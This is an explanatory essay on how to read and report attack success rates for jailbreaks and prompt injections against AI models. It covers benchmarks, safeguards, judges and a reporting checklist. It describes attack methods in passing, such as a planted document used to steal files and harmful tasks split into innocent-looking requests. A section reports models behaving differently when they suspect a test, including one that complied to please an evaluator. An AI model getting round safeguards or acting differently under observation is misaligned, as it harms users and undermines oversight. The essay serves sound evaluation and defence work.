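The live competition came closer to using equally strong attackers. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people. At least one person succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Gemini received more attempts, about 19,600 compared with 12,000, but Dziemian and colleagues found that the models' ranking was largely stable throughout the competition. This is fairly good evidence that Opus 4.5 was harder to attack, at least for these participants.

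The number of scenarios also limits how precisely Opus 5 can be ranked. If all 28 count equally, its 2.0% rate amounts to about half a scenario, and the 2.6% rate for Anthropic's Mythos 5 to about 0.7. A slightly different choice of scenarios could easily reverse their order. Sol's 20.0% amounts to more than five scenarios, so its difference from Opus 5 depends less on which scenarios were chosen.

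The system card also contains tests in which the attacker refined its attacks against the test scenarios. These were the results without added safeguards, with each model allowed to reason before answering:

| Model | Fixed benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding scenarios broken | Computer-use scenarios broken | Browser scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
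| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 has the highest attack success rate on the fixed benchmark, but attackers broke the fewest coding and browser scenarios with it. Mythos 5 was about three points better than Sonnet 5 on the fixed benchmark but 48 points worse in the browser test. The two gaps aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed as well as the attacks, but a change of that size could overturn Opus 5's 14.5-point lead over Muse Spark. Anthropic gives coding and browser results only for Claude models, so they can't show whether it would. The fixed benchmark supports the claim that its attacks work far less often on Opus 5 than on its rivals. Finding out whether Opus 5 is harder to break for someone who attacks it directly would require a test with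 the same attackers working on each model.

### Before and after a defence

A developer who adds a defence usually reports the success rate with and without it. According to VentureBeat, Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines a classifier with a program that audits the agent's behaviour, reduced the success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. This tenfold drop may show only that LlamaFirewall blocks the attacks in the test. Another defence, MetaSecAlign's retraining, worked well against a fixed template but barely affected a search attack.

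Sometimes the direction of the change is certain even though its size isn't. A filter that does nothing except block messages can't make any attack more likely to succeed. If p(a) can't rise for any attack *a*, the maximum can't rise either, so

$$V_{\text{after}}(A) \le V_{\text{before}}(A).$$

The measured rate can still go up when a filter is added. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini without a defence and in 81% with Protect AI's filter. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attacker, so the increase probably comes from variation between searches. Retraining offers no such guarantee, because it changes how the model responds to everything and may introduce a new weakness.

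The result can also depend on how successes are counted. Anthropic tested its models with and without probes that check tool outputs for injected instructions. For Mythos 5 in coding environments, the probes slightly lowered the share of successful attempts, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11 of 40. Those rates correspond to about 36 and 33 successes in 8,000 attempts. Chance could easily explain both changes, so this test gives little evidence that the probes helped Mythos 5. They helped Opus 5 much more, reducing the number of scenarios with at least one success from 13 to 4.

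A better comparison repeats the whole search after adding the defence, with the same budget and an attacker who knows how the defence works. If the rate stays high, the defence has failed against that attacker, and if it falls, the defence has at least made that attacker's job harder. Replaying the old attacks takes less work and can reveal a bad defence just as well, but a lower rate is then much weaker evidence that the defence works.

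### What fixed benchmarks are good for

Fixed benchmarks are still worth using, because almost anyone can run a saved set of prompts, while few buyers can afford to have hundreds of people attack every model they are considering. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) argues that standard prompts, criteria and judges provide a stable reference for comparing systems and successive releases. If a new version fails on attacks that the old version resisted, the developer learns something useful even without knowing either version's worst case.

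Fixed tests are also good at showing that a system falls below a minimum standard. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a toolkit that recombines parts of known jailbreaks. FAR.AI ran it on four models and estimated what an attacker would pay to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimated cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and, according to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

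The price of a successful attack is an upper bound on the cost of breaking a model, just as its success rate is a lower bound on vulnerability. Someone may find a way to break Grok for less than $58. But the $14,000 figure for Fable 5 isn't a lower bound, because it applies only to this toolkit, and an expert with a new idea might spend much less. FAR.AI reports that for some models, expertise multiplied the number of these jailbreaks by ten. So the leaderboard doesn't prove that Fable 5 is harder to break than Grok by every method. It does show that Grok and Gemini failed against known kinds of attack that other developers could already defend against, which is reason enough to fix both models.

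The ranking also applies only to jailbreaks. Sol was one of the two strongest models on FAR.AI's test, but in Anthropic's prompt-injection test its attack success rate was ten times that of Opus 5.

A fixed benchmark becomes less useful as models improve. Anthropic retired an older Gray Swan benchmark because several Claude releases had scored at or near the best possible result, so it barely distinguished them. Two systems with attack success rates near zero may still differ widely under a stronger attack, as GPT-5 Mini did with different defences.

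Developers can also train a system on the benchmark used to test it, deliberately or not. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that comparing two versions of a system on the same benchmark is no longer valid if the developer trained the second version on it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* also warns that a system may learn to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse even when the request inside is harmless. Its attack success rate would fall, but it would be less useful, and the same harmful request might still succeed in an unfamiliar style. Testing harmless requests in the same jailbreak styles would show whether the system is refusing because of the style.

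Replacing the attacks regularly helps with both problems, and Dziemian and colleagues plan to do so every quarter. But rates from different editions aren't comparable, because a rise may mean only that the attacks got better. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running older models on each new edition, if the developers still make them available.

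## From the tested system to risk in use

How much harm attacks do in practice depends on how often people attack a system and what a success lets them do, as well as on how often attacks succeed. Over a period such as a month, the expected harm is

$$R = N \times \bar{p} \times \bar{h},$$

where N is the number of attempts, p̄ is the share of them that succeed, and h̄ is the average harm per success. If people make 10,000 attempts in a month, 1% succeed and each success costs someone $50, the expected harm is $5,000.

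A test in which one attack succeeds 12% of the time doesn't set a lower bound on R. If nobody attacks the system, N and the harm are both zero. If people do attack it, p̄ is an average over the attempts they make, which can be lower than the tested attack's rate. The success rate and the count it is multiplied by must also use the same unit. The rate of success within 200 attempts describes a whole campaign, so multiplying it by the number of single prompts could give a figure up to 200 times too high.

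*Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) makes a similar calculation for flaws in ordinary software. It takes a published estimate of the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw within 30 days and multiplies it by the share of attacks that an organisation's defences let through. With a 20% chance of exploitation and defences that stop 90% of attacks, the result is 2%.

They acknowledge that this estimate can be too low when the first figure covers many separate attempts. A 99% chance of at least one success corresponds to about 4.6 successes on average. Defences that stop 90% of attempts cut that average tenfold, to 0.46, but the chance of at least one success is still 37%, well above 9.9% (a tenth of 99%).

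### Rates with and without safeguards

Anthropic's prompt injection tests show how much the attack success rate depends on the configuration. All rates below are for models that reason before they answer.

| Model and environment | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Single attempts | 17.8% | 9.7% |
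| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Single attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Scenarios broken within 10 attempts | 62.8% | 3.9% |

The first three rows come from the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The coding and graphical interface tests both used Gray Swan's Shade, but with different attacks, although VentureBeat described the difference in results as what happens when the same attack moves to a new setting. Anthropic had asked for a stronger version of Shade for the graphical interface because the earlier one no longer succeeded against Opus 4.5 with reasoning. Opus 4.6 with reasoning also had a rate of 0% in the graphical interface against the earlier version.

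The coding result also depended on the attacker. Before testing Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic and Gray Swan trained a stronger coding attacker, partly against Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.8 ran without safeguards, this attacker succeeded in 57.5% of the coding scenarios. The 0% for Opus 4.6 was not good evidence that an agent would be safe in a coding environment, let alone a graphical one.

In the browser test of Opus 4.8, the safeguards reduced the attack success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.5%. The 31.5% is therefore not a lower bound for the protected product, but it may be one for a company that builds its own browser agent on the model and runs it without the safeguards. The 0.5% may understate the protected product's vulnerability because the red teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

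Anthropic describes another set of results without safeguards, from a bug bounty, as "a lower bound for the practical robustness" of deployed systems. A lower bound on robustness is an upper bound on the attack success rate, whereas people usually read a measured success rate as a lower bound. Anthropic's claim is plausible for the tested attacks if the safeguards only block attacks. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, however, the safeguards are mostly classifiers that alert the model to a possible injection, and the outcome then depends on how the model responds.

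Safeguards don't always help against a persistent attacker. Anthropic tested four models in a graphical interface, each with and without reasoning. Within 200 attempts, adding safeguards didn't reduce the number of broken scenarios in any of the eight comparisons, and it increased in five. There were only 14 scenarios, so one more broken scenario raises the rate by about seven points, and these results don't show that the safeguards made the models weaker. For Opus 4.8 with reasoning, the rise from 50% to 57.1% came from a single success in 200 attempts on one scenario.

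Different safeguards can also have very different effects. In an earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. A headline may omit the tested configuration. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios, but Anthropic found that 3.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards.

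A product can also be easier to attack than the model inside it. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor used a planted document to steal confidential files. VentureBeat reports that the data left through an Anthropic web address that the product's restrictions allowed. A test of the model alone could not have included that route. PromptArmor's attack shows that the product as shipped at the time could be breached this way, but not how often such attempts would succeed.

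### When a model recognises a test

A system may behave differently because it is being tested. Gal compares this to the Volkswagen scandal. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company's cars switched to a cleaner mode in laboratory tests. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory result was a valid but very misleading lower bound on road emissions.

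Language models can often tell tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open-weight models to classify conversations as one or the other, and 24 did better than chance. Given one conversation of each kind, the best model would rank them correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people. Some of this ability is only recognition of a benchmark's format, since the best result fell to 62% when the study separated format from purpose. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, a more capable model, very consistently rated transcripts of real use as more realistic than most of its test transcripts.

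Models' suspicion that they are being tested seems to lower the measured rate of harmful behaviour in most cases. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, examined the written reasoning of three open-weight models on hazardous tasks. All three behaved unsafely less often when they suspected a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the rates were 24% with suspicion and 39% without. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing awareness of being tested from models increases covert harmful behaviour and that adding it decreases such behaviour.

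The size of the effect is harder to establish. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified units in models whose activity changes when the reasoning mentions a test. Holding 5,000 of these units at their usual level almost eliminated such mentions. In one model, QwQ-32B, it also reduced refusals, even in responses that had never mentioned a test. The loss of these mentions explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop occurred because the same units also promote refusal directly. An experiment that suppresses test recognition this way can therefore overstate how much recognition itself changes a model's behaviour.

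A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic found signs of this inside Opus 4.8, but reducing them had only moderate effects on behaviour. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites research in which newer open-weight models mentioned tests more often. Opus 5, however, mentioned them less often than several of its predecessors.

If recognising a test makes a model refuse more, the measured attack success rate is too low but is still a valid lower bound. The rate can also be too high if the model concludes that nothing real is at stake, a possibility that *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* also raises. Nayan and colleagues presented harmful requests with different framings. Telling models that a grader would assess the answer reduced average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, but calling the situation hypothetical increased compliance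 in some mid-sized models, by 30 percentage points in one case. A rate from a test that seems hypothetical might therefore be too high to serve as a lower bound for real use.

The kind of test a model suspects also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found more refusals when a model suspected any test than when it suspected none. Yet its abstract reports that Qwen3-32B's compliance rates were 24 to 46 points higher when the model suspected a test of its abilities than when it suspected a safety test. SayDo gives an example of a model trying to please the evaluator. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that refusing might be correct, then guessed that the evaluation called for pouring a liquid, and it poured. Most of this evidence concerns harmful requests from users, so it may not carry over to prompt injections.

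### Who attacks, and how often

Real attackers may be much weaker than the tested attack. Anthropic expects lower success rates in use than in its graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, because the attacker in that test was optimised against Claude and the agent could always find the injection. In the browser test, Anthropic counted only the injections that the model viewed. If an agent reads one planted page in 1,000 and half of the injections it reads succeed, one planted page in 2,000 leads to a successful attack.

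Some attackers give up, and the provider may ban others before they succeed. Many systems have so little worth stealing that nobody attacks them. Shaffer and Voicu find that attacks on a typical software flaw become less frequent as the flaw ages, partly because attackers move to newer targets and partly because defenders install fixes. In one version of their model, the daily risk from a flaw falls to about a tenth of its first-day level by day 90.

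Averaging the success rate over all attackers is the right way to estimate the total harm from many small incidents, because it doesn't much matter which attacker causes which loss. A shop that wants to know how much money its refund agent will lose next month needs the average success rate of the people who will try to cheat it, weighted by how often each one tries. Using the highest rate an expert could reach would make the estimate far too high.

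Suppose the shop faces 10,000 attempts a month. In 9,900 of them, people copy old prompts and succeed 0.1% of the time. Experts make the other 100 and succeed 20% of the time. The expected number of successes is about 30, or 0.3% of attempts. Applying the experts' rate to every attempt would give an estimate of 2,000. Leaving the experts out would give only about 10, because they cause two thirds of the successes despite making 1% of the attempts.

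The average is reliable only while the mix of attacks stays about the same. If an expert publishes a prompt and half of all attempts use it, still with a 20% success rate, the shop will see about 1,000 successful attacks instead of 30, even though neither the model nor the worst case has changed.

Logs of real attacks can supply these numbers, but they omit attacks that the defences fail to detect. Shaffer and Voicu describe a defence that stops 70% of attacks and never detects the rest, so judging by its logs, it would appear to stop nearly all of them. Test prompts may also differ from real ones. The UK AI Security Institute compared human and machine-generated ways of asking whether one is talking to an AI, and found that the human queries were much more varied. A test built from generated prompts could therefore easily give misleading results for an ordinary population of users.

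If a single success would be a disaster, a company guarding a dangerous capability needs to know what the most capable likely attacker could achieve. The average success rate doesn't measure this, because thousands of failures by amateurs lower the average without making that attacker any less dangerous.

### Jailbroken answers can be wrong

A jailbreak may get an answer that is useless to the attacker. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when someone jailbreaks it. They define the tax as

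$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}},$$

where BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions that the jailbreak gets it to answer. A model that normally answers 80% of questions correctly, but only 60% after a jailbreak, pays a tax of 25%.

Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and testing them would be dangerous. Nikolić and colleagues therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly about biology and mathematics, and used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals. The jailbreaks reduced accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%. One of them, PAIR, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on school problems by up to 91%, which would leave it with about 8% correct answers instead of 94%. Some other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the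 prompt with examples of compliance.

The researchers also reworded school math problems to involve subjects such as bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training would make it refuse. Two of the attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. The researchers used similar problems about things like magical creatures as a control, which makes it unlikely that the strange wording caused the loss. Across attacks, they found no clear relationship between the success rate and the loss of accuracy. Readers therefore can't judge how useful the answers are from an attack's success rate.

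The tax wasn't lower for larger models in that study, but newer research found that it is lower for more capable ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five multiple-choice benchmarks of biological knowledge and reasoning. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2%.

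The two results may differ partly because the studies used different attacks. Most of the newer study's jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, which weaker models often fail to decode. Several of the attacks with a high tax in the older study rewrote the text around the question or translated it. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

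The jailbreak tax remains for difficult work. Averaged over models, it was 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary experiment with an agent, the tax was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training. Even so, Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe. That seems right, because the attackers who matter most will choose the jailbreaks with the smallest tax.

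A correct answer may still do little harm if the attacker could have found it in a library, which was part of Anthropic's position in the dispute over Fable 5. Successful injections also vary in harm. For example, choosing the wrong apartment is usually less serious than sending a stranger the user's medical records. An evaluator who knows only that an attack succeeded can't set a useful lower bound on h̄.

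### One success in a million attempts

If an attack works once in a million attempts and people make ten million attempts a year, the expected number of successes is ten a year. For most goals, ten successes would hardly matter. But if one of them helped someone start an epidemic, it could do more harm than all other misuse of the system combined.

No ordinary red-teaming exercise would find such an attack. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about three million independent failures to show that a success rate is probably below one in a million. The 1.5% upper limit from 200 failures is consistent with up to 150,000 successes in ten million attempts. A measured rate of zero is therefore compatible with a very large risk when N and h are both large.

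Anthropic points out that one malicious instruction on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If a million agents read a page with a prompt injection that works 0.5% of the time, the attacker gains control of about 5,000 of them. The attacker writes the text only once, so limits on attempts per account offer little protection.

The 0.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.8 with safeguards is an average over many injections. It represents about six successes in at most 1,290 attempts, spread over five of the 129 scenarios. But an attacker who can test injections in advance would discard the failures and publish one that works repeatedly. The provider may notice a widespread attack and block it, but if that takes a few hours and the injection has a million readers, many of them could be affected first.

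### When a tested rate is a floor on risk

Under some conditions, a test does provide a floor on risk. If attackers use attack *a* in N(a) attempts, and each success does an average harm of h(a), the total expected harm from all attacks is

$$R = \sum_a N(a)\,p(a)\,h(a).$$

None of the terms can be negative, so the harm from any one attack is a floor on the total:

$$R \ge N(a)\,p(a)\,h(a).$$

Replacing each factor on the right with a lower bound preserves the inequality. Suppose the shop's logs contain at least 2,000 attempts a month to use one published prompt against its refund agent. A test of the live system puts the prompt's success rate at 3% or more, and every success costs at least $20. The shop should then expect to lose at least $1,200 a month. Any attempts missing from the logs can only raise the expected loss.

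For the 3% to carry over, the deployed system must be at least as vulnerable to this prompt as the tested one was, with the same tools and the same or weaker safeguards. The model must not have complied more readily because it recognised a test. Attempts in use must also resemble those in the test, since a prompt that succeeds with small refunds may fail with large ones. Finally, the successes the judge scored must be outcomes that cost the shop money, such as a completed refund rather than a promise of one.

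Evaluators rarely know N(a) before a product launches. They can still give a lower bound per attempt, such as at least 30 false refunds for every 1,000 attempts with this prompt, and leave the shop to estimate how many people will try it.

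## How to report the scope of an attack study

The shop can estimate its losses only if the evaluator tells it which prompt the 3% refers to, which safeguards were on and what counted as a refund. Published studies often omit such details. Chouldechova and colleagues found in their literature review that definitions of the attack success rate are frequently ambiguous, and that the code released with a paper often doesn't include the calculation of the rate.

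When a template succeeds on 12 of 100 goals, 12% is at best a lower bound on how often attacks succeed, so 88% is at best an upper bound on how often the system resists them. A developer's marketing department might still announce that the system is "88% secure", which presents the upper bound as a measurement and doesn't mention the attack.

### What existing guidance asks for

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations for comparing attack success rates. Evaluators should define what they are measuring, for example with a threat model, and choose comparable estimands that would support the intended claim. They should check that a compliant answer to each test prompt would break the stated policy. They should also report the judge's performance separately for each target system and attack, and correct the rates where its errors differ a lot between them. These recommendations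 don't apply to red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. For example, a team that has made an agent leak a password needs to document how it did so but doesn't need to report a rate.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examine cases where a developer concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it failed tests. For existing models, they identify three assumptions behind that conclusion: the evaluators thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the test tasks also can't do the dangerous ones, and the evaluators drew out the model's full abilities. They want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications, and they argue that development should stop if the justifications are inadequate.

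Their proposal is about capabilities, but a developer who claims a system is robust because attacks on it failed should provide the same kind of justification. Stopping development over a missing justification is a severe penalty, and one can accept the duty to disclose without accepting that penalty.

Neither paper specifically recommends that evaluators list the attacks they abandoned or explain why they stopped testing. Leaving out either can make a lower bound misleading, so the checklist below includes both.

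### A checklist, filled in for the study with 12 successes

| What to report | Entry for the hypothetical study |
|---|---|
| Claim and estimand | This template's success rate in one attempt, as a floor on the worst case for attackers who can send text |
| Goals and their source | 100 requests, drawn at random from a named collection |
| Attack patterns tried | One role-play template; none dropped |
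| Access, knowledge and budget | Text access only; no information about defences; 100 prompts |
| Attempts and aggregation | One attempt per goal |
| Configuration and safeguards | Model version, test date, system prompt, sampling settings, tools, filters |
| Judge and its errors | A language model; a person confirmed 8 of its 12 successes |
| Lower confidence bound | About 4% at 95% confidence, based on the 8 confirmed successes |
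| Stopping rule | 100 goals, fixed in advance |
| Attacks not tried | Retries, other templates, adaptive search, long conversations, human red teaming |

The claim belongs at the top because it determines whether the judge's false positives or its missed successes matter more.

The claim also has to state what counted as a success. Trajectory Labs, a company that red-teamed Claude Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities. Its testers reported 11 possible breaks. According to Anthropic, in one of them Fable 5.1 had only identified and patched the vulnerability, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into innocent-looking requests. Four of those sessions ended with a working exploit, but only after a weaker model had supplied the critical parts.

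The count is zero if success means Fable 5.1 produces the exploit alone, and four if it means an attacker gets one with Fable 5.1's help. Anthropic chose the first criterion and expects weaker models could do about as well unaided. Testing weaker models alone on the same tasks would check this.

Readers need to know where the attack goals came from to tell what the rate generalises to, and they need to know the benchmark's edition to compare results over time. On Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July 2026 and 4.8% in September. Between those dates, Gray Swan expanded the test from 28 scenarios to 37 and started running Claude models with some of Anthropic's classifiers on, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 5 became less robust.

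A report should include failed attacks, because readers can't correct for picking the best of fifty templates unless they know there were fifty. It should also describe changes to the test. Before running its automated jailbreak test on Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded one of the graders. It disclosed these changes and reran the test on three older models, so the four results are comparable. The Fable 5.1 card is less clear about a live bug bounty. Another Anthropic card has a section on one across several kinds of environment, but the Fable 5.1 card doesn't, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic skipped the bounty or left out the results.

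The access, knowledge and budget given to the attacker in a study determine which attackers the lower bound applies to. Anthropic describes the threat model for its coding and computer-use tests as deliberately permissive, because the attacker optimises against the test scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. It adds that real attackers typically have neither advantage.

The number of attempts can change a result by orders of magnitude. In the computer-use test, 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, or 0.07%. But the two successes were in different scenarios, so the attacker broke 2 of 14 scenarios, or 14%. A report should give both the per-attempt and per-scenario rates.

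### Which system did the evaluator test?

The configuration deserves more space than evaluators usually give it, because even careful evaluators can be wrong about what they tested. Gray Swan discovered that its runs "without thinking" on several Claude models had used thinking, because the default in Anthropic's API had changed to turn thinking on unless the tester explicitly set the parameter. Anthropic disclosed the error and published corrected results. Evaluators can guard against such mistakes by setting every parameter explicitly and checking the output for signs that the settings took effect.

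A product may also pass some requests to a different model. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyberattack, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In one coding test, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

So the 9.26% describes the product and is a poor guide to Fable 5.1 itself. The zero doesn't fairly measure the model either, because the classifier had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. Anthropic could publish this breakdown only because somebody had recorded which model answered each request.

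These fallbacks probably also explain why attackers broke 13 of Opus 5's 40 coding scenarios in the July card but 27 in September. The September test was the first to include fallbacks, and Opus 4.8 served 57% of Opus 5's requests. Sonnet 5 had no fallbacks in this test, and its result stayed at 7 of 40.

It helps to test a system both with and without its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares variants of OpenAI's model that share a checkpoint but have different safeguards against biological misuse. With the separate classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. With full production safeguards, every variant refused throughout the assessment. An evaluator who tested only with full safeguards would have missed that one of the two layers of protection, the model's own refusals, was barely working in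 the early variant.

### Judges, bounds and stopping

A single accuracy figure for the judge isn't enough. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack succeeds half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Yet the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge more often mistakes failures for successes on the second system. The paper also cites a real case in which two judges frequently misread one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

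Printing the lower confidence bound beside the measured success rate makes it harder to read too much into a small test. If the 14 computer-use scenarios were a random sample, the 14% success rate within 200 attempts would give a lower confidence bound of only about 2.6%.

Stopping at a convenient moment can raise a reported success rate as much as picking the best attack can. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of goals, and the evaluator tries goals one at a time and stops at the first success. The evaluator reports 100% if that success comes on the first goal and 10% if it comes on the tenth. Over many such studies, the reported rate averages 26%. Fixing the number of goals in advance removes this bias. The stopping rule also matters when a search finds nothing, because the reader needs to know whether the evaluators ran out of ideas or money.

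The list of attacks not tried could be endless, so it should focus on those the evaluator has some reason to think would do better. For example, an evaluator who has run one static template should list adaptive attacks, because a buyer may not know that they usually beat static ones.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* two days later. Both companies have since released newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the September cards show how their approaches to disclosure differ.

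| | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection by surface | Separate results for coding, computer use and browser use; tool use in an outside benchmark | Separate results for third-party injections and for users who try to override higher-priority instructions |
| Attempts | Share of attempts, and share of scenarios broken within 10 or 200 attempts | Average per query for prompt injection; results by attacker budget for multi-turn jailbreaks |
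| Adaptivity | Attacker optimised on the coding and computer-use scenarios; browser attacks developed against an older model | Fixed jailbreak prompts, plus attackers that adjust to the model's answers |
| Safeguards | With and without defences against prompt injection; other classifiers stay on | Jailbreak tests without production safeguards |
| Uncertainty | No intervals in the main prompt-injection tables | 95% intervals for the fixed jailbreak prompts |

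Anthropic's results on prompt injection are easier to use because they separate the environments and count both attempts and scenarios. It also published the results of a stronger attacker that made its models look much worse. Gray Swan had trained a new version of its Shade attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding scenarios. With thinking on, these shares of attempts succeeded:

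| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 was the second most robust of these models against the earlier attacker but the weakest against the stronger one. If Anthropic had published only the first column, a buyer could reasonably have chosen Opus 5 over Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injections. The last column also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Fable 5.1 with probes had the lowest attack success rate per attempt, but the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios.

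OpenAI reports the share of attacks that the model resists, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on third-party prompt injections. This figure has the same form as "88% secure", but OpenAI labels it as an average per query in a particular set of tests, so a reader can convert it into an attack success rate of 0.21%. The reader can't tell from that average how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Within 200 independent attempts, the attacker could succeed in anywhere from about 0.21% to 34% of scenarios, depending on how evenly the successes are spread across them. For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI shows how the result changes with the number of attacks, and it counts the model as successful only if it withstands all of them.

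OpenAI also acknowledges that a model trained against automated attackers may learn to resist only those attackers. Half of its fixed jailbreak prompts came from an attacker it hadn't used to generate training data, and it held out the multi-turn attackers as well. But the prompt-injection tests come from GPT-Red, the same automated red-teaming approach OpenAI uses in training, so the 99.79% is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI also explains that earlier GPT models do badly on the fixed prompts partly because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

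A buyer can't use these in-house tests to rank Fable 5.1 against GPT-6 Astra, because the attackers and scenarios differ and neither company ran its tests on the other's model.

### Rewriting "88% secure"

With the details from the checklist, the evaluator in the hypothetical study could write:

> We drew 100 harmful requests at random from a named collection, put each into the same role-play template and sent it to the model once, using the version and settings listed below. A judge model scored 12 answers as harmful, and a person read those 12 and confirmed eight. With 95% confidence, this template succeeds on at least 4% of requests in the collection. We did not try retries, other templates, adaptive attacks or human red teaming, any of which might succeed far more often.

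This wording is longer than "88% secure", and its 4% is much smaller than 12%, but the 4% is a floor that another team could check by repeating the test. A writer with room for only one sentence could write, "One role-play template, tried once per request, succeeds on at least 4% of these requests, and we tested no stronger attacks."

The confirmed rate of 8% can appear beside the bound as the best estimate for this template. The original 12% should appear only as the judge's count, since a third of those successes were false positives.

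A zero needs different wording, because the number to report is then an upper limit. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded in 110 browser scenarios when Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Cowork with auto mode, which combines the injection probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. A headline writer could turn this into "Fable 5.1 is immune to browser attacks". A correct version would be:

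> Professional red teamers developed prompt injections for 110 browser scenarios by attacking Claude Opus 4.7. None worked in ten attempts per scenario on Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. If the scenarios were a random sample of some larger set, these attacks would probably succeed within ten attempts in fewer than 2.7% of that set. Nobody adapted the attacks to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode, so this limit does not apply to an attacker who adapts them.

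It would help to add that the same attacks succeeded in 10 of the 110 scenarios with the safeguards off. Some of the attacks could therefore work, which makes the zero more informative about auto mode. But most of those successes came through fallbacks to older models, so they aren't much evidence about Fable 5.1 itself. The statement should also mention that a program checked whether each injection succeeded, because any successes it missed would make the 2.7% too low.

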